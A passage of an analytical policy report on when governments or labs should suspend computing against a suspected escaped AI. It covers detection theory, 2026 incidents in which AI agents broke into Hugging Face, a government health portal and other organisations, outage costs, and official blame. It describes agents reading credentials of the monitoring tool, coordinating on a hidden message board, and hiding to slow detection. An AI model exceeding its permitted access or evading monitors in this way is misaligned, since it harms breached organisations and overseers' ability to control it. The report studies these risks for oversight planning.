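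Both waiting and suspending computing may do permanent harm. An AI system may copy itself onto unknown machines while officials wait, and may then be impossible to recall. But a shutdown may kill patients whose hospitals lose access to their records, even if it lasts only one night. Officials therefore can't decide just by avoiding irreversible harm, and have to compare how much of it each choice would cause.

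A suspension is still easier to reverse than an escape because most of the machines will restart, though they may take longer than planned. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI paused much of the work in its research clusters and reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August, about a month after the discovery of the break-in, that a significant number of jobs were still paused. OpenAI had reason to be careful, but a government could face similar delays with far more customers waiting. If a suspension overran and cost $60 billion instead of $30 billion, officials who put the probability of a real threat at 8.3% could justify waiting for a test even if the wait made the suspension up to 22 points less effective.

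In the simplest version of Arrow and Fisher's argument, new information arrives whatever anyone decides. With a suspect AI system, though, the decision may affect what investigators can learn. They might need to watch the system run to learn where it connects, or to stop it before it deletes the evidence. The Hugging Face case gives some support for stopping first, because the investigation still succeeded after the runs were stopped. OpenAI's technical report dates the first stops to 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day, partly through files it had preserved.

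### How quickly an alarm can sound

All these calculations start when an alarm sounds, but a real threat may already have been spreading for days by then. Statisticians study that earlier delay in a field called quickest detection. They work out how soon an observer can notice that the pattern in a stream of readings has changed at some unknown moment, without raising too many false alarms.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for detecting when a factory process had gone wrong, using a running score that rises with suspicious readings and falls with normal ones. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version in which the observer knows the odds of a change at each moment and is penalized for every false alarm and every hour of delay. The best policy is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has happened passes a fixed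 level, much like the action threshold. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden dropped the assumption of known odds and showed that Page's method comes close to minimizing the worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. Lorden's version suits AI threats better because nobody knows their base rate.

For the best detectors, the average delay is roughly

*D* ≈ ln(*T*)/*I*,

where *T* is the average time between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and *I* measures how informative each reading is. The logarithm appears because evidence multiplies. If each reading makes a real threat twice as likely relative to a false alarm, ten readings make it about a thousand times as likely. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore takes a fixed number of extra readings, however rare they already were.

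Suppose a monitor checks each hour for an unusual login. It finds one in 10% of hours in normal times and in 30% of hours if an agent is loose. Because an unusual login is three times as likely if an agent is loose, Page's method adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score for each hour with one. An hour without one is somewhat less likely if an agent is loose (70% compared with 90%), so the method subtracts about 0.25. The score can't go below zero, which prevents a long quiet period from lowering it so far that it would hide a later attack.

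While an agent is loose, the score rises by an average of *I* = 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15 an hour. To keep false alarms at least ten years (about 87,600 hours) apart on average, the alarm level has to be about ln(87,600), or 11.4. At 0.15 an hour, the score takes roughly three days to reach that level. A better monitor might detect a sign that appears in 50% of the hours when an agent is loose and still only 10% of the others.

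| Average time between false alarms | Delay with the 30% sign | Delay with the 50% sign |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 43 hours | 13 hours |
| One year | 59 hours | 18 hours |
| Ten years | 74 hours | 22 hours |

The formula somewhat overstates the delays in an example this small. The differences between rows are more reliable. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 15 hours of delay with the weaker sign and 4.5 hours with the stronger one.

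Whether those hours are worth waiting depends on how often real threats occur. Suppose containment effectiveness falls by half a point an hour once a system escapes, so that each hour of delay adds $15 billion to the damage. If officials suspended computing at every alarm, moving from one false alarm a year to one a decade would save an average of $27 billion a year. With the weaker sign, the longer wait would also add about $225 billion to the damage from each real threat, so the change would save money overall only if real threats came less often than about once in eight years. With the stronger sign, the threshold would be about once in two and a half years, because reaching the extra certainty takes less time.

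A second monitor that doesn't share the first one's errors adds its own *I*, so two equally good monitors roughly halve the delay. But an AI system that tries to hide can reduce *I*. If it caused unusual logins in only 12% of hours instead of 30%, each reading would be about 70 times less informative, and detection would take weeks or months instead of days. The theory also assumes that someone reads the results as they come in, but nobody was reading them in several of the 2026 incidents.

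### How long detection took in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July, and OpenAI's technical report records agents still copying data early on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and did not know which model was behind it. The company took two days to end the attack after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

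OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside the company that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

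OpenAI took more than eight days to get from the first confirmed intrusion to the alert. The first stops came about five and a half hours after the alert, but stopping the rest took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

Even in those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some were credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. If officials wait for more evidence, that evidence may therefore become less trustworthy.

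There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's report dates the first message between agents on an improvised message board to 12 May. On 5 July, staff opened a security incident after agent activity knocked out an internal service, which they rebuilt and returned to use on 6 July. A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, says that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board several times, including in late May, but chose not to halt the work or tell senior staff. That looks like a clear mistake in hindsight, but weak signs are usually hard to recognise, and at the time this one may have looked like one oddity among many.

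The delay was much longer when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had noted it by 12 August, during a review of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

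The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach, but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and its staff might have moved faster in an obvious emergency, but a warning that reaches the wrong inbox doesn't help a minister who has to decide within a day.

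Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after reading OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found all three incidents by 24 July and told those affected on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic said two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to The State of AI, a news digest.

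| Incident | First breach | Developer identified it | Affected party heard from developer | Public learned of the AI's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | April | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover its earliest incident, but once it started searching, it found the incident in about a day. This makes the one-day test in the running example seem possible, at least for a developer with complete records. An outside investigator would probably need longer. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, but still could not tell who was responsible.

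If containment effectiveness starts at 50% and falls by half a point an hour, a suspension can no longer prevent anything after about four days. In all three cases, the developer took longer than that to notice what its agents had done. Detection may typically be even slower, since these cases include only incidents that somebody eventually found. But none of these incidents came close to justifying a mass suspension, and a larger attack might be easier to notice.

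### Pausing unless the alarm proves false

In its August statement, OpenAI made pausing the default when its staff are unsure. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

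Simple detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. A pause could therefore begin about an hour after the first sign.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of the more capable Astra model with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

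The rule matters only for alarms that staff can't resolve in time. The earlier example had 1,089 alarms, of which 90 were real. Suppose staff correctly resolve 60% of the real alarms and 60% of the false ones within half an hour. That leaves 36 real threats and about 400 false alarms unresolved. Changing the default from carrying on to pausing would stop all 36 threats, but it would also stop about eleven harmless activities for each threat.

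Pausing is worthwhile here if it does less than about a twelfth of the harm it prevents when the threat is real. A company pausing one of its own test runs would usually meet that condition easily.

The default also affects who benefits from confusion. If staff may stop a system only after proving it dangerous, anyone who hides evidence or answers slowly helps keep it running. If they must stop it unless they can prove it safe, the same behaviour leads to a pause. The second rule may be useful inside a company with strong reasons to keep a system running. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, who says that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial.

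Staff under pressure can still be too quick to declare an alarm false, and an AI system with a goal of continuing to run has a reason to help them do so. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but someone has to decide what evidence is conclusive.

OpenAI has tested the monitoring on recordings of the July incident. In the test, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had followed the rule, they would have had ample time to prevent the break-in. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI built the expanded system after learning what had gone wrong.

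Monitoring worked less well on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The 30-minute rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, so it may not have applied to this one. OpenAI also found that reviewers of some alerts had assumed that an agent had not got out because it had failed to get the information it was seeking, a mistake that limited the value of fast detection. The company has since revised its procedures.

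OpenAI is also removing people from some of these decisions. Its technical report says it is working on ending evaluations automatically if staff don't answer a page. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdowns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can now order a stop through the Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, and that if the Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it recovers. An attacker who disabled the system would therefore also stop the models. Automation saves time, but a faulty monitor could stop a great deal of work before anyone checked.

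A government could use the same kind of default for a mass suspension, with a different deadline. If a suspension's effectiveness falls by half a percentage point an hour, officials who put the chance of a real threat at 8.3% can wait about 22 hours for a conclusive test, and those who put it at 3% can wait about 65 hours. They could agree to suspend if no such result is likely within that time. But someone could then cause a mass suspension just by setting off an alarm and keeping investigators confused for a day. OpenAI's mistaken pauses mainly harm OpenAI, but a government's would also harm hospitals and banks. Before adopting such a default, the government would need much better evidence about how many alarms investigators can settle in time.

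## What a suspension costs the economy

The $30 billion cost of a suspension in the running example is invented, and no real figure exists. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts, accidental outages and internet shutdowns. These sources cover different parts of the cost: unavailable AI services, idle machines, disruption to businesses that rely on the AI and to other customers of the same data centres, harm to health and safety, and the restart.

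### What the AI companies would lose

The AI companies' sales are the easiest figures to find. In August and September 2026, Reuters and Axios, both relying on unnamed sources, reported annual revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Together that is about $370 million a day.

Anthropic has since published its accounts to sell shares. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* puts its revenue from July to September at $16.96 billion, or $184 million a day. With OpenAI still at $70 billion a year, the total rises slightly to $380 million a day. This total will soon be out of date because Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

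The lost revenue is only a rough measure of the cost to society, which could be higher or lower. Many customers pay a monthly subscription, which the company keeps if the service is down for a day. Others would run the same job a day later and pay for it then. Some of the revenue comes from use that the companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

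People usually buy a service because it is worth more to them than it costs, so a suspension could cost customers more than it costs AI companies. Suppose a firm pays $10 a day for an engineer's AI tools, and the engineer would get $150 less work done without them. The firm then loses fifteen times as much as the AI company. If that ratio held for everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell, a day without their services would cost customers about $5.6 billion. But if the engineer could do other tasks that day and catch up later, the firm would lose almost nothing. The revenue figure leaves out Google, SpaceXAI and every other developer.

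Idle equipment costs money too. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. Spread evenly, that half comes to roughly $0.29 billion a day. Adding this to the lost revenue would be a mistake, because that revenue pays for the equipment. The exception is equipment that isn't serving customers, such as machines training a new model, because lost sales don't include its idle time. Training can usually resume from the last saved copy, though.

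### Businesses that depend on AI

CIOL reports that by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. It is much less clear how much these businesses would lose without AI.

Some of the best evidence comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data-protection authority intervened. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises research on Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, although they closed notably fewer issues (entries that track bugs and other tasks). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which appears to describe the same research, reports a sample of 36,000 users.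 Experienced developers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones did more and better work without the chatbot.

Workers may also keep some of what they gained from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes failed. During the outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it.

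These findings suggest that the first few days without AI might cost little, but they come from a time when people mostly used AI as a helper. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but if even a small part of that gain is real, the engineers couldn't make up for losing Claude by working late.

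At the high end, Anthropic's prospectus cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and describes it as probably too low. Over six years that would be about $10 billion a day. A company selling its shares has a reason to prefer a high figure, and a forecast of AI's total impact doesn't measure how much of a day's work people would lose and how much they would postpone.

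### The outage of 3 September 2026

Businesses briefly lost several AI suppliers at once on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced its outage to a routing error and applied a fix after about half an hour, though more errors followed. Claude recovered by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours after a failure at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis.

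Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. But Anthropic rents computing from the company that runs Grok, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, and some people suggested that users of the other failed services had rushed to ChatGPT. The coding tool Cursor also failed, even though it can use models from several suppliers, and it attributed its failure to the problems with Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

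Analysts told ITPro that companies should arrange to use more than one model. That would help in an ordinary outage, but a mass suspension could stop all the suppliers at once. Darren Guccione of the software company Keeper Security argued in ITPro's article on kill switches that smaller companies may be the most exposed, because they tend to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

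News reports on the outage give the number of complaints, but no estimate of its cost. Complaints are a weak substitute. On 1 December, more than 80% of the problem reports during one incident concerned ChatGPT, when the actual fault was in a service that business customers use to check their usage, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*

Shorter failures are common. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reports that one monitoring service counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November, and that another put the 11 November disruption at about 10 hours. Most businesses evidently get through outages of several hours, but nobody has seen the effects of one that lasts five days.

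### Other customers of the same machines

Two large computing failures give some idea of how much a suspension could cost customers who may not use AI. The main estimates for both come from Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages and so benefits when businesses worry about them.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix estimated the cost at $5.4 billion in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), using its monitoring of technology services and its records of past failures. The estimate covers lost revenue and added expenses, as the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains, but only for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. It leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States.

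A separate estimate allows a rough check. The analytics firm CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Parametrix thought insurance would cover 10 to 20% of the losses, and Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. If insurance covers 10 to 20% of everyone's losses, CyberCube's range implies a total loss of $2 billion to $15 billion. The estimates agree mainly because that range is so wide.

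The losses were also very uneven. Six airlines lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days' revenue, while the 130 manufacturers lost a total of $36 million, or less than six minutes' revenue. The cost of a suspension will therefore depend heavily on who is using the machines, and a government that doesn't know who they are could misjudge the cost by a factor of a hundred or more.

Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia failed on 20 October 2025, making rented machines there unusable, much as a compute suspension would. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that the outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million. Core services were largely unavailable for about two and a half hours. For another seven and a half hours, customers had trouble starting new machines, which hurt those who needed extra capacity for the morning rush. The worst part came at night in the United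 States, so the same failure at noon would probably have cost more.

CyberCube estimated that the Amazon outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the lower end. *Amazon's DNS problem knocked out half the web, likely costing billions* reports that the head of Catchpoint, a monitoring company, told CNN the cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. World output is about $118 trillion a year, or $323 billion a day, so he could be right only if the failure of one cloud region eliminated most of a day's output worldwide.

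Parametrix's estimate gives only a crude daily rate. The two phases lasted ten hours, and *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) puts the whole outage at 15 hours. Scaling the estimate from either duration to 24 hours gives a range of $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion a day. At that rate, it would take 20 to 40 such failures, each lasting a full day, to cost $30 billion. Northern Virginia is Amazon's largest region, so most others would cost less to stop.

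### Why the second week may cost more than the first day

Some losses are permanent. An airline can't sell yesterday's empty seat, and a restaurant can't serve last night's dinners today. Others are mostly delays. A payroll office can pay staff late, and people who can't order a refrigerator on Monday can order it on Wednesday. If they buy it from a different shop, the first shop loses a sale but the economy loses very little. Estimates that add up companies' losses, as Parametrix's do, can therefore overstate the cost to society.

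How much lost work a business can make up depends on its spare capacity. If a firm can work 10% faster than usual and its customers will wait 20 working days for late orders, it can make up two days' work. If computing stops for one or two days, the firm only has to pay for overtime. It permanently loses three days' work if computing stops for five days, and eight days' work if computing stops for ten.

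With *k* for spare capacity, *T* for the number of days customers will wait and *d* for the length of the stop, the share of work permanently lost is

1 − *kT*/*d*

when *d* is greater than *kT*, and zero otherwise. In the example the firm loses 60% of its work in a five-day stop and 80% in a ten-day stop. Data centres that normally run close to full capacity have a small *k*, so AI computing might be harder to catch up on than office work.

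The first days also cost less because hospitals have stocks of medicine and shops have stocks of goods, but these eventually run out. After several weeks the daily cost may start to fall as firms move to other suppliers or go back to paper, although some will have gone bankrupt by then. For all these reasons, officials shouldn't estimate the cost of a ten-day suspension by multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by ten.

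### Health and safety

Healthcare companies lost more than any other sector in the CrowdStrike failure, about $1.94 billion by Parametrix's estimate. This figure measures financial losses and can't show how many patients were harmed, because a cancelled operation costs a hospital about the same whether the patient recovers or dies.

A dollar total can obscure deaths even when it assigns them a value. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the 200 deaths from delayed care in an earlier example would add $2 billion to a $30 billion cost, an increase of less than a tenth. Yet those deaths might be a minister's main reason to refuse the order. Officials would do better to see the estimated deaths listed separately, next to the dollar figure.

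Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe. He recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance, and expects officials to be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm would be manageable. The cost-loss rule supports him, because if better preparation cut the cost of a suspension from $30 billion to $15 billion, the action threshold would fall from 2% to 1%.

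### Starting again

Switching the machines back on may take longer than the suspension. In the Amazon outage, problems starting new machines lasted almost three times as long as the main failure. After the CrowdStrike failure, industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than those using the cloud, according to Parametrix. A government could give notice, as California's utilities do before cutting power in fire weather, so that customers could shut down in an orderly way, but the notice might also warn the AI system.

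Security checks after a suspension could add much more to the cost. Suppose a suspension lasts three days and affects 10,000 customers, and investigators can then clear 500 of them a day. The last customers get their machines back after another 20 days, and the average customer waits about ten. Most of the lost time would come after the emergency was over. Clearing hospitals and payment systems first would reduce the cost even if the checks went no faster.

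A suspension may also leave customers with half-finished orders, for example if an AI agent has charged the buyer but not yet notified the warehouse. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. These organisations have probably not practised fixing the work a stopped agent leaves unfinished either.

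### What national internet shutdowns cost

Governments have often cut off the internet in their own countries, usually during protests or elections, and economists have tried to estimate the cost. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown in early 2011 at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. That figure includes the business lost by telecommunications and internet companies but not the effect on tourism, call centres and online shops, so it covers little more than what this report calls the first layer.

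*The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity* (2016), a report by the consultancy Deloitte for Facebook, estimated that a highly connected country would lose about 1.9% of its daily GDP for each day without the internet. Deloitte drew on research about how much internet access adds to economic output. In *Internet Shutdowns Cost Countries $2.4 Billion Last Year* (2016), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, based his estimate on the digital economy's share of GDP and the length of each shutdown. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, built an online calculator that uses a similar method.

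The methods can produce very different estimates. For a highly connected country with a GDP of $1 trillion a year, a tenth of it from digital business, Deloitte's percentage gives a loss of about $52 million a day. Assuming that all digital business stops gives a loss of about $274 million a day, more than five times as much.

Neither figure is clearly better. Research on what people gain from getting internet access may understate what they lose when it suddenly disappears, because by then banks have closed branches and the paper forms are gone. Treating all digital business as lost counts purchases that people only postpone, and it leaves out losses at factories and hospitals that aren't digital businesses but can't work without a connection. Multiplying a fixed daily loss by the number of days also ignores how the loss changes over time.

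Comparisons between internet shutdowns and a compute suspension are also limited, because computers inside an office or factory still work during a shutdown. In a compute suspension, people may have a working connection but get no response from the data centre.

### Shutting down the global internet

A worldwide internet shutdown would be a more extreme measure against an AI system that had already spread across the globe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could carry one out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its conclusions don't apply directly to a mass compute suspension.

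One method is to attack the system that networks use to tell each other where to send data. If every major backbone company withdrew its routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic safeguards might reverse such a sudden change. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it already controlled.

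Vermeer thinks it might be easier to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The bigger weakness is that an AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on, while most people would be unable to find their bank's website.

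The last method is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes, including satellites and companies' private cables. A full disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it infeasible.

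Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, but doesn't estimate the cost of either.

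The methods used to estimate the cost of national shutdowns also give a rough figure for a worldwide one. At Deloitte's figure of 1.9% of world output, a shutdown would cost about $6 billion a day, and at 10% it would cost about $32 billion. A week would cost between $43 billion and $226 billion. If the threatened loss were $3 trillion, as in the running example, and a week's shutdown prevented a tenth of it, officials would need to be at least 14% sure that the threat was real to justify the lower cost, and at least 75% sure to justify the higher one. The true threshold could easily be higher, since these costs leave out most of the physical harm a shutdown would cause.

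### The estimate so far

Suspending only AI services for one day would probably cost far less than the $30 billion in the running example. Suspending many large cloud regions for a week or more could cost much more. The figures below overlap and cover different groups of people, so their sum would be misleading.

| Layer | Best available figure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost AI services | $0.38 billion a day in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | High for Anthropic's revenue and moderate for OpenAI's; low as a measure of the cost to society |
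| Idle equipment | About $0.29 billion a day for Anthropic, mostly the same loss as the revenue above | Moderate for the commitments; low for their spread over time |
| Businesses that depend on AI | Close to zero in the Italian evidence from 2023; $5.6 billion a day if customers lose fifteen times what they pay | Very low |
| Other customers of the same machines | $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion a day for American companies if one very large cloud region stops | Moderate for a few hours; low for several days |
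| Health and safety | No measured figure for deaths or injuries; $2 billion for every 200 deaths at $10 million each | Very low |
| Restart | No reliable figure; may cause more lost time than the suspension | Low |
| Global internet shutdown, for comparison | $6 billion to $32 billion a day, leaving out most physical harm | Very low |

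## What a false alarm costs the officials who order it

The cost-loss rule counts society's potential losses, but the official who decides whether to suspend computing also risks their career. If investigators find no threat, everyone who lost money or missed an operation will know who signed the order. If the suspension prevents a catastrophe, there may be no visible evidence of it, and many people will believe that nothing would have happened anyway. An official may therefore hesitate even when the probability justifies acting. Fear of blame can also push an official toward suspension, because a catastrophe they failed to prevent can cause far more anger than an excess of caution.

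### How blame moves the threshold

Suppose an official cares only about blame. Let *A* be the blame for a false alarm and *B* the blame for a miss, and suppose for now that a suspension would prevent all the harm. Suspending is then the safer choice for the official when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

| Blame for a miss, compared with blame for a false alarm | Official suspends if the probability is above |
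|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 49 times as much | 2% |
| 199 times as much | 0.5% |

Society's threshold for suspending in the running example is 2%, so the official's interests match society's only if a miss brings 49 times as much blame as a false alarm. If a miss brings nine times as much, the official will do nothing about a threat with a 5% probability, which costs society $45 billion more on average than suspending. If a miss brings 199 times as much, the official may suspend at a probability just above 0.5%, where a suspension wastes about $22.5 billion on average.

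A suspension that only partly works protects the official less from blame. If the public still gave an official who had suspended computing half the blame for a miss, the 2% in the table would rise to about 4%.

If nobody can tell that a successful suspension was necessary, the official who ordered it takes the blame for a false alarm even when the threat was real. The threshold for ordering a suspension then becomes *A*/*B*, the blame for a false alarm divided by the blame for a miss. This makes the most difference to officials who already want strong evidence. When a miss brings twice as much blame as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. When it brings 49 times as much, the threshold stays near 2%, because nearly all suspensions ordered at that probability are false alarms anyway. An AI threat might leave better evidence than a volcano that doesn't erupt, because investigators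 could search the stopped machines for stolen passwords or copies of the system and show the public what they found.

### An evacuation with no eruption

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, produced more and more earthquakes for a year before it exploded on 8 July 1976. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect, who represents the French state on the island, asked everyone to return to normal life. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of what the scientists and officials did next.

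The scientists disagreed. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, said no magma was involved and there would be warning signs before a violent eruption. On 10 August another expert, John Tomblin, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Scientists then reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested new magma was close to the surface. On 15 August three of them, including Tomblin, told officials the process was irreversible. The prefect ordered the evacuation of 73,600 people within a day, although about 2,000 refused to go.

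The prefect had good reason to fear ordering an evacuation too late. An eruption on the nearby island of Martinique had killed about 28,000 people in 1902, and in May 1976 the French president had visited Guadeloupe and asked for a "zero risk policy". Taken literally, this would require an evacuation at any probability of eruption above zero. The prefect also learned from the president's request that the government would find a missed eruption harder to forgive than a needless evacuation.

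On 16 August the prefect said there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that nothing would happen. This was far more confident than Tomblin's estimate, and it meant he could not later defend the evacuation as a reasonable precaution that had proved unnecessary. No major eruption came, and the glass turned out to be from an eruption in 1530.

The 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe during volcanic unrest lasted four to six months, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). Nobody died, but the evacuation cost about $342 million, or roughly $4,650 per evacuee. It also damaged the economy of Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, and reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana export port from there to Pointe-à-Pitre. Komorowski and colleagues report that many people still think the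 authorities exaggerated the danger for political reasons. A compute suspension could cause similar suspicion if it stopped one company's data centres and left a rival's running.

The decision was probably sound, and an international committee endorsed it that November. In 2007 Hincks and colleagues combined the judgements of seven volcanologists with the observations available in 1976. They estimated that at the end of August there had been about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. The volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended and had learned from 30 more years of research, so they could not fully recreate the uncertainty of the time. But even Tomblin's 12.5% is above the 10% threshold that Marzocchi and Woo later calculated for Vesuvius, although a calculation for Guadeloupe would use different costs.

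The length of the evacuation is harder to defend. By 19 September an American laboratory had reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass. Officials reopened some areas that month, but the evacuation did not formally end until 15 December. An official who sends people home too early would be responsible for any deaths that follow, while keeping them away for another week looks like continuing the existing policy. Officials deciding when to end a compute suspension would be in the same position.

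The false alarm seems to have harmed public trust in scientists and authorities more than it harmed the careers of those who called for the evacuation. The scientist who lost his post was Tazieff, whose reassuring forecast had proved right. His institute dismissed him in October after he publicly attacked its report of fresh glass.

### An eruption with no evacuation

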